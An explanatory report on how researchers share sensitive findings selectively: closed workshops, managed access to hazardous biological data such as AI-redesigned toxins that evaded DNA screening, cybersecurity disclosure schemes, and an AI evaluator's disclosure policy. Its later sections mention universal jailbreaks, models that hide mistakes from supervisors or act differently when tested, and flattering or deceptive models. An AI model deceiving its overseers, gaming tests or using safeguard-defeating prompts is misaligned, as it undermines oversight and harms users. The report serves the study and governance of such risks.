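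Meetings also let people test ideas before anyone has defended them in print. Participants at the CSET workshop listed many possible signs that AI was taking over AI research, then ranked them. At Oxford, the vote on defences shaped the report before anyone had drafted it. Reviewers can offer similar criticism of a paper, but usually after the authors have done most of the work.

People who meet at a closed workshop can keep working together afterwards. Brundage and Avin's team sent their draft to everyone who had attended the Oxford workshop and to some outside experts. Of the report's 26 authors, 16 are on the participant list. The CSET workshop brought together people who had publicly taken opposite positions. Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically, and Sayash Kapoor had helped write *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects slower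 change. That November, writers from the two camps published an article on their common ground, and Toner and colleagues trace its points of agreement to discussions at the workshop.

### Unnamed speakers and selected guests

Readers can't ask an anonymous speaker for evidence. Nobody outside the CSET workshop can find out whether the thousand training environments were any good, or whether the researcher who saved hours on some tasks lost hours on others. Readers have to decide how far to trust the authors, who vouch for the speakers.

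A guest can also repeat only part of what happened without breaking the Rule. In his essay, Jones mentioned the four developers who accepted the 10% estimate. He had given a fuller account on television a month earlier. According to the unofficial transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*, he said "the vast majority of the room" moved to the disagree side when guests were asked to agree or disagree. The two accounts are compatible, since most of the guests were not top AI developers, but they leave very different impressions. Someone who read only the essay would have had no guest list to use to check his account with others who were there.

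Official summaries can be similarly vague. After discussions of AI and cyber risk, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants had "emphasized" the need for people who could translate between AI developers and government. "Participants" could mean two people or all of them. Readers also can't tell from the summary whether the company representatives privately thought that governments understood AI well enough.

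The choice of guests has drawn protests at government AI summits, and it also makes agreement harder to interpret. In May 2026 Jones told CNBC that 80% of the people at a recent gathering of AI experts and model makers supported regulation, a larger share than before (Aesop Academy, 2026). Without both guest lists, outsiders can't tell whether people changed their minds or the organisers invited different people. The 90% threshold at Asilomar has the same weakness, because it measured agreement among people the organisers had picked.

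Similar conclusions from different meetings are weaker evidence when the same people attend than when the groups are chosen separately. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the report of a May 2026 meeting of scientists on AI safety in Singapore, names its contributors and says that they speak as individuals. Eight of the 14 people listed on its steering committee had already signed at least one IDAIS statement. Readers can discover this overlap because both sets of organisers published names, which a strict reading of the Chatham House Rule would not allow.

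Guests at the CSET workshop disagreed widely about how likely AI research was to automate itself and accelerate out of control, but most agreed that this was possible and worth preparing for now. Inviting opponents made that agreement more credible than it would have been among people who already expected the worst, though its credibility still depends on which sceptics accepted the invitation.

### Do closed meetings change anything?

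The clearest effects are on research. The Oxford workshop produced a report, and the CSET workshop produced both a report and the article on common ground. Signatories of the Beijing dialogue wanted a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval, but did not settle what meaningful approval would involve. Clymer, Duan and colleagues took up that question at a two-day workshop with 20 participants and in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Toner and colleagues later cited both the red line and this paper in work that came out of a third closed meeting.

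However, Isabella Duan, who co-wrote the paper, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so the paper shows little influence beyond the organisers. None of this shows that the meetings had to be closed, either. An open conference might have prompted the same papers, though perhaps fewer company employees would have been willing to talk.

An effect on what companies do is harder to show. OpenAI sent staff to the Oxford workshop, and some of them co-wrote the report, which urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing. A year after the report appeared, OpenAI held back GPT-2 over concerns about misuse. The workshop and report may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI's staff were already worried enough about misuse to attend.

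The evidence on whether these meetings affect government policy is mostly testimony, much of it from people involved in them. According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, by International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when scientists presented the Beijing statement to them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and IDAIS signatory, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025. Concordia's chief executive also signed that month's IDAIS statement. Officials can express polite enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, and neither account identifies a decision that changed as a result.

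Some of the people involved hold influential positions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes. All three have signed IDAIS statements. But they were already prominent scientists and policy advisers, which is probably why both IDAIS and CnAISDA wanted them.

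The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives more independent support, arguing that senior Chinese AI figures helped make safety a legitimate policy priority in China by taking part in international forums and statements. But its examples are the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain and a public statement on extinction risk, so they are weak evidence for the effect of closed scientific dialogues. It also dates Chinese scientists' interest in AI safety to the late 2010s, years before the first IDAIS meeting.

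In 2026 CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, wrote that experts had already discussed many of the technical questions about AI misuse at IDAIS and in other unofficial talks, and that the main obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China was now political. It advised avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions before official talks. Scientists at a workshop can recommend such restraint but cannot arrange it.

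## How do vetted researchers get methods, code and data withheld from the public?

Under managed access, applicants who pass vetting receive the withheld material. Researchers who want to check a dangerous result need this access because, although they can hear about the result at a closed workshop, they rarely receive the data there. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended a similar arrangement for two bird flu studies, but nobody could make it work.

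### The bird flu papers of 2011

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers because the results might help someone make a weapon.

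In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to cut the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports the chair's explanation that the board did not mean to keep those details from people with a legitimate need to know. Those people would presumably have included health officials watching wild birds for the same mutations.

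*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over the journals, so it could only recommend the cuts. It also had no one to distribute the missing details. One team was Dutch and the journals had readers worldwide, so it was unclear who could decide which scientists should see the methods. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was "able and willing" to decide this.

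In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which had more information on how the viruses spread. The board reversed its decision because its members agreed that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. One member, Ken Berns, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that the people involved had found they "couldn't make redaction work" because they had no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take the job. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

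It is hard to know how much each reason mattered. The new information might have changed the board's mind anyway, but the board would at least have had a choice if there had been a working way to share the details.

### GPT-2's research partners

OpenAI had an easier task in 2019 because it owned the model it was withholding. During GPT-2's staged release, which ended that November, the company gave the full model to four research groups under legal agreements. Cornell University studied how believable people found the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had retrained the model on a specialised subject.

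The partners' findings influenced OpenAI's decision. Cornell's survey respondents gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest model, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. By then the two master's students had already published their replica, in August. The agreements let outsiders study the model early but could not stop anyone from rebuilding it, since the students could work from OpenAI's public description and other people's open code without a leak from a partner.

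### A flaw in DNA screening

A more lasting arrangement grew out of a study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so that nobody can just buy the gene for a toxin. The comparison depends on resemblance, but AI tools can design proteins that look unlike anything in nature and may do the same job as a natural one. The team wanted to know whether such designs would get past the checks.

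In 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used freely available tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of the toxin ricin as a case study for a workshop. The screening software at two large DNA companies missed them. The team then widened the test to 72 proteins (62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins) and worked with the companies on better software.

The team ran the whole study on computers and made none of the proteins, so it had to estimate which designs might still be harmful, mainly by predicting their shapes and comparing them with the originals. The updated software caught far more of the designs that looked most likely to work. These estimates assume that a protein's shape is a fair guide to what it does, which Wittmann calls a first approximation.

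Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a patch for the original problem within a week or two. The team kept the work confidential while it tested broader fixes, and in about July 2024 it told an industry consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations. Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years. Some advisers thought the team should never share such information, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The team put out a cautious preprint in December 2024, and when it submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had left out.

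For each piece of information, the authors asked how much it would help someone with bad intentions, given what was already public. They could then restore much of what the preprint had omitted. These details mattered for persuading people as well as for replicating the work. Co-author Tessa Alexanian recalled that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, because it contained data.

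### What IBBIS holds, and who can have it

The material that still seemed too risky to make public went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where Alexanian is technical lead. It is divided into three tiers. The least sensitive contains the rewritten protein sequences, which would save a malicious person from having to generate them. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught and which it missed. The most sensitive contains the code, which would let someone run the whole process without having to build it.

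Researchers apply with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, as Horvitz explains in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. Alexanian says the designers thought more about "what gets you out" than what gets you in. Applicants at a recognisable institution who have a reason for wanting the data should not find it hard to qualify, and those without an institution can explain why. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can open up material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close.

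Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. He and Alexanian described the scheme when it was new and gave no figures for requests, approvals or refusals.

IBBIS could do what no agency would do in 2012 partly because its job was smaller. The researchers were willing to share their data, the journal agreed, and no government had to choose the recipients. The DNA companies, which most needed the findings, also had their patches before anyone could apply for access. With the bird flu papers, health officials in many countries might have needed the details at once.

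Makers of screening software are also setting up their own channel. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a consortium founded in 2024, the SBRC, that has written data-sharing agreements for flaws like this one and plans a permanent working group. A flaw in one screening tool often affects others, so warning only one maker does limited good.

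### From application to appeal

Suppose a doctoral student at a small university in Ghana writes free screening software and wants some withheld data to test it. The student could face most of the checks below under one scheme or another, though no scheme described here imposes all of them.

The gatekeeper first has to establish who the student is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests automatically checking an email address or phone number for low-risk tools. For higher-risk tools, someone would phone the student or check a government ID. The gatekeeper would also look for publications or conference appearances that connect the student to the scientific community.

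*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether AI models give out dangerous biomedical information, asks applicants to state their research purpose and provide a plan for handling the data. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello propose also checking grant documents and contacting someone else at the applicant's university who knows about the project.

The university may have to vouch for the student too. FITBIR's *Data Access Request* (2026), the form for a US database on brain injuries, requires a signature from a separate official at the applicant's institution and states that requests from personal email addresses will fail. Security requirements can be a bigger obstacle. Since January 2025, new requests for certain human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have required compliance with a federal security standard, NIST 800-171, according to the University of Pennsylvania's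 *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*. A large American university can spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of projects, but a small university in another country may have only one student who needs the data.

If the student passes the vetting, the next step is a contract. Under the *BioDisclose* terms, recipients must not share the material, use it to make a model more capable, or reproduce sensitive parts in public. They may also get only the smallest portion their stated aim requires.

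After sharing the material, the gatekeeper can check whether recipients keep their promises. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose logs of who opened which file, hidden marks that identify the source of a leaked copy, and decoy entries that raise an alarm when opened. They admit that hidden marks may not survive editing and that an honest scientist could mistake a decoy for real data. Logs are more dependable, but they only cover activity on the gatekeeper's own computers.

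As Alexanian describes the process, IBBIS sends a student whose request it refuses a list of reasons, and the student can write back to dispute them. Bloomfield and colleagues report that decisions by the NIH committees that control access to genetic data are difficult or impossible to appeal, and that some scientists find them arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to hear appeals, whereas IBBIS handles disputes over its own refusals.

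### Using the material without taking it away

Once a recipient has a copy, the gatekeeper mostly has to rely on the contract. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes an alternative, in which a developer keeps control of its AI system and lets people use it without handing it over. The developer can then limit what they do with the system and make it hard for them to copy it or remove its safeguards. Shevlane was mainly concerned with AI systems, but a research team can treat its data and code in the same way.

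Medical researchers already use trusted research environments, such as England's OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Approved users submit code to run on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues want similar environments for the most dangerous data on viruses, where the final check would cover hazardous biological information as well as breaches of privacy. Existing environments have not had to support training large AI models, which would need far more computing power.

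Carter and Butchello apply the same reasoning to biological AI tools. They would allow looser checks when the developer hosts a tool and can watch how people use it than when researchers receive a complete copy.

| Risk of misuse | Who may have a complete copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Legitimate users whose identity is clear | Anyone |
| Medium | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool | Legitimate users whose identity is clear |
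| High | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool |

By this standard IBBIS practises managed access but not quite structured access, since approved applicants receive the data after signing an agreement. It could instead run an applicant's screening software on the stored sequences and report the score. That would be enough for a company that only wants to know how well its product works, but not for a researcher who needs to look at the sequences the software missed to work out why it missed them.

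### Proposals for standing rules

The IBBIS scheme covers one paper, whose authors spent well over a year negotiating the arrangement. Several proposals from 2026 would give the next team a starting point. Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. NTI plans to follow it with clearly defined risk levels and a platform that demonstrates managed access in practice.

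Bloomfield and colleagues would go further and write the rules into law. They sort data on pathogens into five levels by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous things. Most biological data would be in the lowest level, with no restrictions, and data in the top two levels would stay inside trusted research environments. They have some evidence that data matters in this way, since two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when developers left certain viral data out of their training. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and the government would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

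An independent Pathogen Data Board would define the levels and review the most worrying experiments. It would give the United States the kind of authority that was missing in 2012, but the bird flu problem was international, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their plan will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The definitions also need work. The draft levels use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in older US policies because scientists have to judge what it covers. They leave the Board to write something more exact.

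Some AI safety researchers already use tiered access for their own material. *BioTIER* (2026) is a set of biology questions for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. AI developers will be able to get it before they release a model, but biosecurity researchers will need extra vetting to see the most sensitive questions. This resembles the controlled-access level of Navaie's disclosure ladder.

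### Can replicators do their job?

A team repeating the protein study would need the sequences, the record of what the screening software caught, and the code, all of which IBBIS offers. The team would also need the original and updated versions of the screening software, some of which is proprietary. Without the cooperation of the software's makers, outsiders could regenerate the designs and check the study's calculations but could not rerun every test.

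Nondisclosure terms limit what replicators can say about their results. Replicators could presumably report whether they got the same detection rates, but not publish the sequences that explain a difference. Readers would have to trust two teams instead of one. That would still be an improvement on AI alignment research, where Navaie estimates that the share of papers citing an independent check of their main claim is unlikely to be above 28%.

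The rule about sharing the smallest necessary portion hinders critics more than collaborators. Someone who wants to extend a study can usually say which files would help, but a critic who suspects that the authors miscounted or dropped awkward cases needs to see everything, including material the authors consider irrelevant. Carter and Butchello recommend that gatekeepers accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A gatekeeper who follows this advice should be ready to give critics all the material.

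### Waiting times and costs

Neither Horvitz nor Alexanian mentioned a deadline for IBBIS to answer requests. Scientists who want to use restricted search terms or sequences on a biology platform can fill out Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, and approval may take up to 30 days, according to the form. NIH data committees can take months, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, who want the law to guarantee a fast answer.

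Delay matters because the findings go out of date. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the protein study, noted that its AI tools were already two years old when the paper came out, and would like someone to repeat the study every six months. A three-month wait for data would use up half of that time. So far, the longest delay has come before anyone could apply, while the team worked out what to release. Wittmann hopes their example will spare other teams most of that delay.

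Microsoft gave IBBIS, which controls access to the material, an endowment of undisclosed size to store and distribute it in perpetuity. Few research groups have a sponsor like that. Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed small international organisation that was planning a similar scheme for similar data. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly legal fees on data agreements and export controls. University researchers often have no budget for either.

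Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a shared research environment, with user fees helping to keep it running. But government money has drawbacks. Scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by a US national laboratory, and one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some researchers may be reluctant to identify themselves in case their interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

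Private funding can also create conflicts of interest. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that whoever enforces data rules should be neither hostile to scientists nor one of their patrons. IBBIS employs one of the protein study's authors, and its endowment came from the company that employs two others. There is no sign that these ties have affected any decision, and the expert committee offers some protection. But the people most likely to find a mistake in the paper must request the data from an organisation with a stake in the work. IBBIS could reduce this concern with little effort by publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

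## What does cybersecurity's experience of sharing secrets show?

AI researchers took many of their ideas about selective sharing from computer security. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from that field, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. One of the students who replicated the model complained that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

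Security teams have decades of experience sharing secrets with chosen recipients. In 2019 Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that AI researchers look at the institutions that manage these disclosures, such as Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

### ISACs and groups that rely on vouching

Brundage and colleagues wanted AI to have a body like cybersecurity's information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each of which serves one industry. The US government began encouraging industries to set up ISACs in 1998, and banks opened theirs the following year. If criminals email new malware to a bank's staff, the bank sends its ISAC the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. The ISAC warns its other members, usually without naming the bank, and they can block the same email that morning.

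To join an information-sharing group, a company typically has to work in the industry, pay a fee that rises with its size, and sign an agreement on how it will handle what it receives. This light check works fairly well because the members face the same attackers. The check would be weaker among AI developers, since the rival most able to exploit a finding about training may be another member.

Smaller groups choose people more carefully. Ops-Trust, a private community of specialists who keep the internet running, takes no applications. Members nominate people they have worked with, and other members vouch for them. FIRST, a global association of teams that respond to cyberattacks, asks for two existing members to sponsor each new team. Newcomers to a private mailing list that tells Linux distributors about unfixed flaws also need a known person to vouch for them, and the list limits embargoes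 to 14 days. Sponsors have good reason to be careful, because they lose standing if they vouch for someone who leaks. But this system excludes competent people who know nobody in the group.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Members of a group need to know what they may repeat. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains. In the examples below, a hypothetical AI company has found a prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models.

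| Label | How far a recipient may pass the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | No further than the people in the conversation | The working prompt, which the finder reads out to one engineer at each affected company |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | To colleagues who need to know | An explanation of why the prompt works |
| TLP:AMBER | To colleagues and clients who need to know | A filter that business customers can install |
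| TLP:GREEN | To the wider security community, but not through public channels | A warning that attacks of this type are increasing |
| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone | General advice, once the companies have fixed the problem |

Under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the source. TLP limits where the information goes but does not by itself hide who supplied it, which is roughly the reverse of the Chatham House Rule. Like the Rule, it depends on trust unless the parties write it into a contract.

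TLP also doesn't specify what recipients may do with the information. Some teams add a second set of labels for this, the Permissible Actions Protocol. Under its strictest label, defenders may search their own records for traces of an attacker but may not do anything the attacker could notice. That instruction is much easier to follow than a rule to use a training technique only for safety.

### The US government's automated feed

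Email is too slow for some attacks, so in 2016 the US government launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes warnings directly between computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as a malicious web address. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The indicators use a common language called STIX and travel over a system called TAXII. CISA removes the supplier's name from each indicator, and its software flags personal details for a human to check.

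The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, has audited the service repeatedly. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, and include defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
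| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In each of the last two big swings in volume, a single contributor accounted for most of the change. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing because of what The Record calls "unspecified security concerns". In 2024 a cybersecurity company joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

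Even the recovery is smaller than it looks. The 2024 total adds up three collections and apparently counts most of the new company's items twice, because the company put more than four million into each of the two largest collections. Without that company, the open collection would have held about 545,000 items, compared with about 514,000 the year before. The older figures are also uncertain. In *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), the inspector general could not confirm CISA's claim that volume had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020.

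Nearly all participants were free-riding in the early years. According to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only two of 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018. A company that only receives warnings does no direct harm to the others, because it doesn't use the warnings up, but if almost every company does this, there are few useful warnings to receive.

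Some of this comes from inability rather than selfishness. Some federal agencies told CISA that they could not yet produce original indicators that would be useful to others. Others were reluctant to spend resources preparing their findings for outsiders, or preferred to share only within the government. CISA did not help much. It had no dedicated staff for the service in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 the service's manager spent a fifth of her time on it.

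Recipients complained more about usefulness than about quantity. In the 2020 audit, 11 of 17 participants said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do, and five called the service effective or helpful. Participants later told CISA that they could cope with the volume but had trouble picking out what mattered to their own industry. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general's auditors approached 135 participants, and the ten who answered found the service useful. The service costs about $1 million a month to run.

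CISA also tried a more exclusive channel, giving 2,315 classified indicators in 2023 to a small number of companies that run critical infrastructure. It shared none in 2024 because it had decided that the results didn't justify the technology and staff required.

An AI safety finding would suit an automated feed even less than these indicators did. A computer can block a malicious web address without much explanation. But a report that a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test consists almost entirely of explanation, and someone has to read it, believe it and work out whether their own model does the same.

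### The legal protection, and its expiry dates

Companies that share threat information with competitors risk antitrust trouble, and disclosing that they were attacked can expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks for companies that share threat information with the government or each other, and exempts what they share from public-records requests. In return, they must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the protection can cover reports that people send manually as well as those sent automatically.

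Congress wrote an expiry date into the Act, and the protections lapsed on 30 September 2025. They returned on 12 November, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*, then lapsed again for a few days before Congress revived them in early February 2026. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in November, partly because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

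Only the House version of the annual defence bill contains the ten-year extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks notes that new committee leaders could change the situation in 2027, but the Act expires before then.

Sources disagree about how much the Act matters. In *Implementation of CISA 2015*, GAO, Congress's auditor, credits it with the development of automated sharing tools. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that DHS was already building AIS under other powers. It also warns that without the Act, the exchange of threat information between companies "may collapse". But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance,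 a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" since the long-term authorisation ended, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

Daniel's experience is an imperfect test because the protections were in force for most of that year, and companies had reason to expect Congress to restore them. One Senate bill would have covered the first gap retroactively. Still, his experience suggests that established groups can survive on habit and trust for a while, and that the law matters more to companies deciding whether to start sharing.

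The Act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could be stretched to cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, so a prompt that breaks a model's safeguards might qualify. A discovery that models hide mistakes from their supervisors probably would not, because there is no attacker. The Act therefore may not protect rival developers from antitrust law if they exchange that kind of finding.

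### Telling the maker first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives the secret to the one party that can fix the problem. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a web browser reports it privately to the browser's maker. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and the two agree on a date to publish. If the maker does nothing, the researcher publishes when a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that often mediates between researchers and makers, normally allows 45.

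The disclosure deadline exists because a software maker that faces no publicity may leave customers exposed for years. It also means nobody has to trust the maker's view of when the public should know. Finally, software flaws are fairly easy to find, so the deadline limits the time criminals have to find the same one before the public is told.

Embargoes become fragile when many parties have to prepare. In 2017 Google researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. The companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux that were part of the fix and worked out roughly what they were for, without needing a leak. This forced the companies to move the announcement forward to 3 January.

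### Microsoft's early warnings

When Microsoft releases its monthly security fixes, attackers compare the new code with the old, find the flaws, and attack customers who haven't updated. In 2008 it therefore started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives vetted security companies details of flaws before the fixes come out, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Microsoft tells some of them earlier than others.

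In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, which lets people control a Windows computer remotely. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised that the code contained a packet of data he had written for his private report. Microsoft had shared that material with MAPP members, and in May it expelled one of them, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. Auriemma's packet had accidentally worked like the hidden marks that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biological data.

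The 2025 case was less clear. That May, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin broke into SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of software flaws, said that Microsoft sent MAPP members details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft published its fix on 8 July, but attacks had started the day before, and the fix proved incomplete. Attackers broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed groups based in China, and Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether MAPP had leaked.

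Childs was convinced that someone had leaked. The timing is suspicious, but people already knew from the contest that SharePoint contained a serious hole, and a skilled team might have found it independently. When Microsoft changed the rules that summer, it did not say publicly what it had learned. Companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive sample attack code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix.

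In 2012 Microsoft had punished a company for breaking a promise, but in 2025 it decided that some companies could not safely make the promise at all, however honest their staff, because their country's law might oblige them to break it. The restriction seems reasonable, but customers of those companies now have to wait longer for protection, and it can't stop a leak from a member in any other country.

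### When there is nothing to patch

The vulnerability details that MAPP shares are of little use to an attacker once customers have installed the fix, so a leak usually leaves them exposed for only days or weeks. Without a fix, an embargo has no obvious end date.

Shevlane and Dafoe's best example of a flaw with no easy fix is a method for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, which a computer security researcher published in 2003. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and building owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal practice in computer security.

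Much AI research is more like research on locks than on browsers, because what it reveals is hard or impossible to patch. A company can retrain a model that flatters its users, but there is no faulty line of code to replace, and a better test score may not prove that the flattery has stopped. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the company can't update their copies. An embargo on a cheaper way to train powerful models only delays publication, because there is no flaw to fix in the meantime.

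Sometimes even the defence has to stay private. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to spot. Forgers could use a public detector in the same way, so it may be safer to share the detector only with the platforms that need it, for as long as it works.

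Other AI findings do fit the software pattern. For example, after researchers found that AI-designed toxins could evade DNA screening software, its makers could patch it, although some of the data behind the discovery is still restricted.

### How Transluce divides AI flaws

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to cover both situations in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, which separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if nearly everyone agrees it is bad, malicious people could use it to cause harm soon, and a specific, practical technical fix exists. The category includes ordinary software holes and a small number of severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which defeat those safeguards for almost any request.

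Transluce generally tells the developer about these weaknesses first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

Most of what Transluce finds belongs in the other category, behavioural flaws, which include flattery, deception, manipulation, and a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. These flaws have no standard deadline, and Transluce may publish without warning the developer. It considers whether a fix is possible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, users can switch to another one as soon as they know, while a criminal gains little from the news.

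The lack of a fix can therefore be a reason either to publish immediately or never to publish. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can patch the system, as with downloadable models. Suppose it finds a prompt that makes such a model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. This may not be a security vulnerability under Transluce's own definition, because no practical fix exists, so the 60-day limit would not apply. The most dangerous findings could stay private with no date for reconsidering them. A review date, which Navaie wants for every restriction, would fill this gap without forcing anyone to publish.

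Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts to check a repair. A developer that saw all of them could train its model to refuse those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Software makers can cheat in a similar way, but anyone can inspect a published patch, while the effect of retraining shows up only in new tests.

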